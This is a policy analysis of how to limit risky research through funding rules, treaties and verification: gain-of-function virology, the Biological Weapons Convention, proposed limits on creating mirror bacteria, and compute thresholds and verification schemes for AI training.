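To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years, laboratories would need to work for about 30,000 laboratory-years without causing one. That would take 50 laboratories six centuries. During the 2014 pause, the NIH commissioned a full risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, which mostly compared the risks of different experiments because it found too little data on accidents and human error to estimate absolute risks reliably.

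In 2003 and 2004, workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS in laboratories, and the Beijing infections led to an outbreak of nine cases and one death. Some scientists suspect that the 1977 flu pandemic began with a laboratory strain or a vaccine virus that had not been weakened enough.

Better records would narrow the estimates of i. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed requiring the institutions it supports to report any incident at the two highest containment levels, as well as suspected laboratory infections and releases that might endanger the community. The current rules cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the proposed ones would add natural human pathogens. Recorded incidents would then probably rise even if laboratories did not become less safe.

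### The case for the research and the case against it

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that if scientists know which changes let a bird virus spread among mammals, health agencies can look for those changes in samples from farms and choose vaccine strains early. They add that natural selection already acts on new variants every day, without any containment.

Critics reply that agencies sample too few animals to give much warning, and that the effect of a change often depends on the rest of the virus. They also fear that published results could help an attacker. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that safer methods, such as computer models and studies of isolated viral proteins, could answer most of the useful questions. Supporters respond that only a complete virus can show whether the changes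 work together. Critics consider that experiment dangerous because it may create a strain that nature would never have produced.

Each side is more convincing about a different part of the field. Tests of drug resistance or vaccine strains bring clear benefits and rarely create a pandemic risk, but broad definitions can cover them, as the exemptions after 2014 showed. Deliberately making a highly lethal virus more transmissible is much harder to defend. A failure could kill people in every country, while the benefit depends on health agencies acting on a warning about a strain that may never appear.

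### What a funding condition can reach

A funder can check much of this through paperwork, as with the gene-splicing rules of the 1970s, because it sees proposals in advance and can stop paying. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal life-science money must also report relevant work that other sponsors pay for.

A company that takes no federal money has no such duties. The U.S. Government only encourages it to adopt similar procedures and warns that not doing so may affect later applications. The policy states that stopping all such American work would require a new statute, and it leaves privately funded research to a working group. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent oversight body, according to the Washington Examiner.

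Foreign laboratories are even harder to oversee. After the dispute over the Wuhan experiments, the NIH asked EcoHealth for the laboratory's notebooks and original files. The Wuhan institute did not provide them, and in 2022 the NIH terminated the institute's part of the grant. This was the heaviest penalty a funder could impose, but it did not produce the records. The 2026 policy bans all funding for research in countries of concern, which stops American money from supporting dangerous work there but also removes the limited right of access that came with it.

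Nobody has published a count of gain-of-function projects that moved to private or foreign sponsors during the pauses. Such moves are plausible, but no agency collects the data needed to detect them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main international limit on this research is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and has almost 190 member states. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether the treaty allows an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible depends on whether its purpose is to design a vaccine or build a weapon, though the work may look the same in both cases.

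Tonnages like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention would help much less in biology, because a small sample of an organism can grow into a large stock. The Biological Weapons Convention has a UN support office of about four people and no inspectorate. Members promise to report each year on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many do not.

After the Cold War, governments tried to add inspections. In 1992, after revelations about the Soviet weapons programme, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits ended within a few years, as Russia kept its military laboratories closed and the Western governments worried about access to their drug companies. Meanwhile, government experts studied 21 possible verification measures, and in 1995 negotiators began drafting a protocol. By 2001 their draft ran to about 200 pages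 and provided for declarations of relevant sites, visits to them, and investigations of suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators said the measures would not catch a cheat, who could hide the work or present it as medicine. They also said visitors might learn commercial secrets and details of American defences against biological attack. The American drug industry shared the worry about visitors, unlike the chemical companies that had helped design their own inspections. Supporters of the protocol conceded that inspectors might miss a secret programme, but argued that declarations and visits would make one harder to hide.

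The American position clearly illustrates the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The trade-off is severe here because weapons work and defensive research look so alike.

In December 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to consider compliance and verification again, along with ways to follow new science. In December 2024 Russia blocked a package to create two new bodies, one to review scientific advances and one to organise assistance. Another session in August 2025 also ended without agreement. The following month, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, but did not explain what it would measure.

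## Mirror bacteria: a proposed ban before the organism exists

Scientists are asking for a ban on mirror bacteria before anyone has made them, whereas the pauses on gain-of-function research began after scientists had already made the viruses in dispute.

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all these molecules had the opposite form. A laboratory might one day build one, but evolution cannot turn an existing bacterium into one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once.

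### The warning of December 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They reasoned that immune systems, which identify microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, would recognise mirror-image molecules poorly. Bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply and kill the infected person, animal or plant.

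Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but Adamala and colleagues think there are enough nutrients without handedness to sustain them. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

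Biologists in the 1970s responded to a similar fear by breeding bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory. Adamala and colleagues consider this approach inadequate for mirror bacteria, because safeguards can fail through evolution or human error, and anyone with the cell could remove them fairly easily. The 1970s survival test also allowed a few bacteria to survive, which would be unacceptable if a single mirror bacterium could spread unchecked.

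The evidence for the danger is indirect. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the processing that normally triggers an immune response, but nobody has observed a mirror cell infecting anything. The signatories' history gives the warning some weight. According to Think Global Health, they included two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working towards the technology. Most were sceptical of the danger before they studied it.

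### Who has asked for a moratorium or red lines

Several bodies have since taken positions, most of them described by Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*.

| Body | Position |
|---|---|
| Signatories at the Spirit of Asilomar conference, 2025 | No mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium |
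| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | A global forum to define red lines |
| US National Academies | No position; held a workshop in September 2025 |
| Several American funders | No money for research aimed at creating mirror life |
| UKRI, Britain's main public research funder | Lists mirror biology among topics with potential for misuse |

The US government's funding policy of July 2026 mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote. Ireland wrote in February 2026 that he saw no sign of a formal moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told him he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted one.

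These efforts are less independent than their number suggests. Eleven people who co-wrote the *Science* article advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to support the discussion. The fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop, and it provides staff support for an international group that is preparing recommendations on where to put guardrails. Two of the four co-chairs listed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, also co-wrote the article. Several of the forums therefore share a starting point, though this does not make the article's warning wrong. The working group does have useful reach, since Liu heads a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another co-chair, Maria Leptin, is president of the European Research Council.

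An international conference on mirror life took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to the Russian-language news site KZ24. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in The Straits Times, calls for global rules, limits on work aimed at creating mirror life, and screening of DNA and RNA orders, without restricting useful mirror molecules.

### Markers of distance

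A ban on the finished organism is as clear as a ban on nuclear explosions, since any living mirror cell would break it. But it may come too late. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND Corporation study, that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. An earlier limit needs a marker that shows how much work still separates a laboratory from a mirror cell.

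| Marker | What a limit would allow | What it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | All work on mirror components for other purposes | Projects that set out to create mirror life |
| Size of the largest mirror protein | Short mirror proteins, including many possible drugs | Large ones, including harmless ones |
| Mirror ribosome | Mirror molecules made by chemical synthesis | A potentially simpler way to make mirror proteins |
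| Complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Individual mirror molecules and partial sets | The last stages before a cell |
| Living mirror cell | Everything short of the organism | The organism only |

Fady would start by forbidding research that leads directly to mirror life, which he calls an uncontroversial first step. A funder can apply such a rule by reading the stated aims in proposals. But like any limit based on purpose, it would still let a laboratory make many of the same components while developing drugs, and a later project could use the results.

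Unlike the other markers, the size of the largest mirror protein is a number, and chemists can measure it accurately. But it mainly reflects their skill at synthesis. A cap on size would rule out a single large protein, which is no threat on its own, but would let a laboratory collect hundreds of small ones. Chemists have already made large working mirror proteins, so a low cap would also prohibit existing research. The *Science* article does not propose a size limit.

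The kind of component is a more informative measure. Every cell has ribosomes, the molecular machines that build its proteins, so a working mirror ribosome would be a major advance. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats it as the next milestone after mirror building blocks. At the workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that making one might be a red line. Another participant, Joel Schneider, noted that significant technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living cell. Whether to draw the line there therefore depends on how far a mirror ribosome is from a living cell, which specialists cannot yet estimate.

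Adamala and colleagues propose a later limit, which would prevent anyone from producing a mirror genome, a full set of mirror proteins, or an equivalent set "sufficient to enable the construction of a mirror cell". The word "sufficient" is hard to apply because nobody can be sure which set is enough until somebody builds a cell. If a cell needed 400 proteins, a laboratory that had made 399 would still comply. Regulators could set the limit at 100 instead, but they would then need to agree on which proteins count.

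Any of these markers can become less protective as methods improve. If regulators set a limit where five years of work remain, and methods then become twice as fast, the margin shrinks to two and a half years even if nobody crosses the limit. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend regular reviews as new approaches appear.

### Who could check

Chemists can readily determine the handedness of a purified molecule, so an inspector with a sample could tell whether it was a mirror component. If that component were banned outright, any amount would be a violation. Knowing where to look would be difficult because the materials fit in an ordinary laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention, which some experts would like to use to ban mirror cells, also has no inspectors.

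Funders and suppliers are better placed to notice such work. Adamala and colleagues suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, though suppliers don't always know why a customer wants them. Suppose customers place 10,000 orders a year, five of them for a project to build a mirror cell. A screen that flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest would pick out four or five of the project's orders and about 100 legitimate ones. A small office could follow up 100 false alarms, but it would face about 1,000 if the legitimate market grew tenfold. A buyer could also avoid the screen by using a supplier in a country that did not take part.

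### The dispute over precursors

Hardly anybody in this debate defends making mirror bacteria. In their slides, *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and three colleagues (2025) agree that nobody should create them, but criticize the *Science* article for not specifying which precursor technologies should be allowed. This is only partly fair, because the article explicitly exempts individual mirror proteins and nucleic acids made for research or medicine, as well as much work on synthetic cells of normal handedness. It does not settle which technologies between these and a complete mirror bacterium should be allowed, including the mirror ribosome.

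Any benefits lost to a ban would be in this middle ground. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and often does not react to them, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Researchers also see uses in diagnosis and data storage. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a mirror ribosome, but some biotechnologists expect that one would simplify production. Fady told Ireland that he would prefer nobody to make one, but could accept its use outside cells if researchers never put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. That condition would protect the medical use but be much harder to check than a ban, because whether a ribosome was lawful would depend on the experiment.

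Evans and colleagues prefer decision points, at which researchers stop and weigh the evidence before continuing. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology), a RAND scientist replies that this works only for people who follow rules. Someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not yet do the expensive foundational research, but could take over once legitimate laboratories had done most of it. He therefore wants a firebreak, a gap too wide for such a person to cross, and accepts that this may mean losing some beneficial applications.

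The disagreement is largely about whom the limit has to stop. If the main danger is a careless or overconfident laboratory, decision points allow more useful research and may be enough. If it is a malicious group, a laboratory that behaves perfectly can still add to the danger by deciding to proceed. The firebreak argument is strong against publishing nearly complete methods but weaker against early work on mirror drugs, which leaves most of the steps toward a mirror bacterium undone.

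Others doubt the size of the risk. Speakers at the National Academies workshop disagreed about how mirror cells would fare in nature, and some thought natural barriers might stop anyone from making a self-replicating one. Immune systems use sugars to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and some of these sugars already differ in handedness between species, so recognition may not fail as completely as the warning suggests. KZ24 reports that British science advisers thought reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape immunity but might also make it less able to infect cells.

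Adamala and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty but argue that the benefits of a mirror bacterium are too small to justify the risk. This argument is convincing for the organism itself, even if the chance of disaster is low, because the harm could be irreversible and other methods can make the same molecules. It does not determine how much useful research on precursors to give up.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has drawn up experiments that could safely reduce some of the uncertainty without bringing mirror life closer, including tests of how immune systems respond to mirror components. The Centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Such tests might weaken or strengthen the case for a ban, but they cannot reproduce a whole cell. The *Science* paper and the Asilomar statement both allow for reconsideration if new evidence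 is reassuring enough. Neither defines a result that would meet that standard, whereas the one-in-100-million test did so for gene splicing.

One workshop participant, Romy Chakraborty, thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. A restriction set now might block a harmless technique and miss one that turns out to be dangerous. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe responds to people who say it is too early by asking what signs would show that the time had come. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warnings, so they reject waiting to see how the science develops. Restricting the wrong techniques is a real danger, but regulators can revise a restriction more easily than they can recall a released organism.

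### Why a limit may be harder to agree in ten years

The parties to a ban on mirror bacteria would have little to give up compared with the nuclear powers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage when experts raised the alarm, whereas mirror bacteria do not exist and appear to have few benefits. No company sells products made by mirror cells, and no government is known to have a military programme to develop them. BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be working to create mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects in the past. But Kalra and colleagues say that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell.

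The cost of creating mirror bacteria also makes a ban easier to maintain. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, cited estimates of $500 million to $1 billion in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million, less than 1% of the lower estimate, to a team that hoped to create mirror cells. A full-scale project would need a large funder, and there are few enough of these that they could agree to refuse.

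This advantage may not last. If, for illustration, the cost halved every three years, $500 million would fall to about $50 million in a decade, and far more organisations could afford it. The *Science* paper puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away, but advances in synthetic cells and in making mirror molecules could shorten the remaining work even if nobody was trying to create mirror life. According to the Straits Times commentary, AI is also bringing mirror life closer, and KZ24 reports that *The Economist* has called for restrictions on AI systems that might help with such research.

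A successful mirror-drug industry would create companies with investments and trade secrets to protect. Orders that look unusual today would become routine. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the technology would become more widely integrated into the economy while its uses remained hard to tell apart, and they found no agreements on technologies with both features.

Military interest would make a limit harder still. Kalra and colleagues warn that a government might reject the scientific concerns or believe it could control mirror life as a weapon. They recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so, and share risk assessments with China early. Such a commitment is easier to make now, while neither country has a mirror-life programme.

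## AI training compute: limits counted in operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that chips perform while a model learns from data. AI developers can estimate it before a training run starts, whereas nobody can measure how close a laboratory is to making a mirror cell. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so regulators use compute as a proxy for capability, which nobody can reliably predict. A large run also needs chips, power and buildings, which outsiders can count.

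For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the total as

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model. An outsider who knows neither figure can work from the hardware:

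FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of the peak achieved

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. It reported using 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. An outsider who assumed the chips ran at 40% of their peak would get 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 16% too high. Assumptions of 30% and 50% give 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25. Errors of this size matter little when thresholds are ten times apart, but they could cause a dispute about a run close to a threshold.

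### Thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for new models since August 2025 | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk": the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
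| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 | Published safety information and incident reports, with more duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

None of these rules caps training compute. Developers count the operations themselves, and one that exceeds the threshold a hundredfold can still lawfully train its model if it carries out the required duties. The thresholds therefore work like the declaration thresholds for chemical factories. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

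The American order also required companies to report data centres that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

### Proposals for a cap

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The most detailed draft since then comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The team fears that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

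| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Free up to 10^22 operations; approval and monitoring above that; banned above 10^24 |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10^23 |
| Keeping AI chips outside declared sites | No cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s |

The ban would start at a tenth of the European threshold and a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above that limit. Many of those models are public, so the draft lets people keep using them but limits how much anyone can change them.

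The 16-chip limit follows from the other numbers. Running at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner of undeclared chips could do small experiments but would need a long time to break the ban. Scher and colleagues present all their figures as best guesses that need more study. They would rather limit what a model can do, but say that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

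In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus, autumn 2026), the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday propose a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose what share of their computing goes into making AI more capable, and that auditors check the logs. In their example, pacing cuts this share from 66% to 20%. A company could still do as much of this research as before if it expanded its total computing 3.3-fold. Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capabilities research and other work is hard to define. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even when companies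 try to cheat, but this is an estimate for a proposed scheme and has not been measured.

### Registers of chips

Under the Scher draft, each country would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register listing each chip's location, type and serial number. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

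New chips are easier to count than chips already sold, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors could start counting at the factory. For chips already sold, Fithian points to purchase and tax records. But existing records have large gaps. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

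One way to check a register remotely is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. Nvidia has built optional software that estimates a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think exporters, officials or auditors could start verifying chips' locations, owners and uses within about a year. The immediate purpose is to enforce American export controls, but they say the methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

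### Power and satellite images

Big data centres are hard to hide because of their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Independent researchers already use satellite images and public permits to locate them and estimate their capacity. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments about finding clusters with the time each cluster would need to break their ban. The calculations use the same speed as above and assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

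| Size in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | Challenging |

(Large clusters would take somewhat longer in practice, because coordinating many chips wastes time.)

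Clusters of a few hundred chips are the most troublesome because they fit in an ordinary commercial building but could be used to break the ban within weeks or months. Satellite images alone would not reveal them.

A higher cap would be much easier to police. Fithian says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, five months of training would be about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 1,300 times the proposed limit. Inspectors who wanted only to prevent runs on that scale could ignore clusters of a few hundred chips. Scher and colleagues chose a much lower limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because they expect methods to improve.

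### Records, samples and inspectors

A register shows where chips are but not what they do. A chip could keep a signed record of its work, for example by storing a short mathematical fingerprint of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the training run the owner declared. Current chips can already prove which software they started with, but a government with physical possession of a chip could tamper with it in many ways. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop records that could withstand covert tampering by a state. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also concludes that such mechanisms are possible in principle but may take several years.

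Chip owners could declare every job they run, and inspectors could rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. Suppose a country declares a million chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who checks 3,000 chips at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05. Even when a job was declared honestly, a rerun may not match exactly, since chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. The parties would have to agree how much difference to tolerate, and a cheat could try to stay within that limit.

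Several research groups are working on ways to make sampling harder to fool. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway that would fingerprint and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that an owner could not later claim to have run a different job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips, including cases where researchers hid training inside a job declared as answering users. These laboratory recordings are a start, but they cover only one type of chip, and a state would have time to design jobs that imitate permitted ones.

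Cryptographic proofs could in theory show what a chip did without revealing the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which proving a single use of a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. That is far too slow for a service with millions of users.

Inspectors could already use a cruder method and require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Inspectors can see and test the cables. If they could not confirm what some chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off.

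One American and one Chinese inspector would also both have to approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in person, after examining the training code and data. The draft forbids them to take any data away, but they could still remember useful ideas. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to this problem and adds that better AI analysis makes it worse, because the tools that help inspectors find a violation also help them infer secrets from the records they receive.

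Daley considers a weaker agreement in which the United States and China would only declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. This would reduce surprises without limiting either country's progress. But it would fail if one side expected a lead to bring lasting dominance, because it would want to keep its progress secret.

### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

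*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because each depends on an input that is hard to produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips and nuclear material are both expensive, countable, and produced by a few suppliers.

A centrifuge is a closer match for a chip. Operations correspond to separative work, since both totals are the number of machines multiplied by the output rate of each and the time they run. The 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit in the proposed ban, while Iran's permitted centrifuges would have taken 14 months to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. The finished model corresponds to the enriched uranium, but this part of the comparison fails in three ways.

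Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can copy them without limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. Inspectors could ship Iran's uranium abroad, but they cannot recall a model once its developer has published it.

Second, enrichment leaves evidence that inspectors can measure. Chips are not radioactive, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* observes that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates forbidden from permitted computation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no instrument can yet check the models themselves for harmful behaviour as reliably as inspectors check missiles.

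Third, the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The material needed for a bomb, by contrast, depends on physics and the designer's skill, and the IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantity for decades.

Inspectors could still count machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker, who believes that with enough preparation the problems could become no harder than those that nuclear arms control overcame. But AI inspectors would have to rely much more on measuring the machines than inspectors in Iran, who could also measure what the machines produced.

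### How quickly a fixed cap drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap permits g^t times as much effective training after t years.

| | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective training under a fixed cap after one year | 3 times | 6 times |
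| After two years | 9 times | 36 times |
| After three years | 27 times | 216 times |
| Cap needed after two years to match 10^24 at the start | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Time for 16 H100s to do what the original cap allowed, after two years | 81 days | 20 days |

At 3-fold a year, a run of 10^24 operations would match the 1.3 × 10^27 estimated above for Astra after about six and a half years, and at 6-fold a year, after four.

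Published estimates of the rate vary widely. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in recognising images had halved every 16 months, a rate of 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the halving time for language models at about eight months, with a range of five to 14. That is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year in January 2025. A rate of 6-fold a year is slightly above Ho and colleagues' range.

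One reason for the spread is that an algorithmic improvement may help a large model much more than a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) concluded that efficiency had risen far more slowly for small models than earlier averages suggested. If so, the capability achievable under a low cap might rise more slowly than under a cap near the frontier.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Regulators who lowered a cap on a fixed schedule could fail to account for such a jump.

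The draft therefore lets its technical head lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. It also bans research that would make training much more efficient, and limits monitored runs to a list of approved methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on declared chips cannot stop researchers from finding better methods in a secret data centre and using them there.

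Growth in hardware makes a pause harder to maintain even if methods do not improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a case in which the United States and China stop improving their models but keep adding computing power. Suppose a state can hide 1% of its chips, and those chips would need two years to produce a model better than the paused ones. Once the state's total stock has quadrupled, the hidden 1% would need only six months. The other side would then have less time to respond to a secret advance, much as Iran's breakout time shrank when it installed more centrifuges. A treaty can slow this by limiting chip production. The Scher draft allows such limits but does not require them.

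### What the count misses

After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to good results. California's law and the EU's rules both count the operations used in this stage, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports disagreement about whether a threshold should cover computation after the first stage. The Scher draft's limit of 10^23 operations for older models would need a rule for adding up successive runs. Otherwise a developer could train the same model ten times, each time just under the limit.

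A cap on training compute does not limit the computation used to run a model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 10^16 operations. A hundred attempts at a hard problem use about 10^18, which is far below any training threshold, but they may solve a problem that one attempt would not. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because in August 2025 they did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that checking how people use models would become harder the longer an agreement took.

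In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, training a model with seven billion parameters on all of them once would take about 1.7 × 10^20 operations. This is about a sixtieth of the level at which the Scher draft requires monitoring, although the small model gains some skills that took far more computation to create.

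A developer can also split training across many sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^22 operations, using chips on three continents. At most 14 groups of eight H100s worked at once, so no single group would have exceeded the 16-chip limit. The draft treats chips that work on one job as a single cluster wherever they are. That makes an unapproved run illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were working together. The draft also limits the memory of undeclared clusters and restricts research on training split across sites.

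### Military data centres

Armed forces and intelligence agencies run large computers for work that may have nothing to do with AI, and they will not want foreign inspectors in their facilities. The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Scher draft does not fully exempt sensitive sites but offers them a lighter regime, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. The draft acknowledges that other parties may find this unfair.

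Under a lighter regime, a military data centre with 10,000 H100s could break the ban in little more than a day at the speeds in the table above, so occasional visits would be useless. Slow cables and power meters could help without revealing the content of the work, but the military would have to let somebody install and check them.

A data centre would also be easier to hide on a military base, which may have its own power supply and already keeps visitors out. Scher and colleagues think large secret state data centres probably do not exist yet, but could appear as governments come to see AI as decisive for security. Inspectors who demanded access could then meet the same resistance as inspectors did in Iraq after 1991.

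### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side, and they match closely except that the Chinese one uses the term "AI". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that by 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, considered the dialogue established. He expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

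Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to require human involvement in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The agreement he described covers how armies use AI and sets no number that anyone could check.

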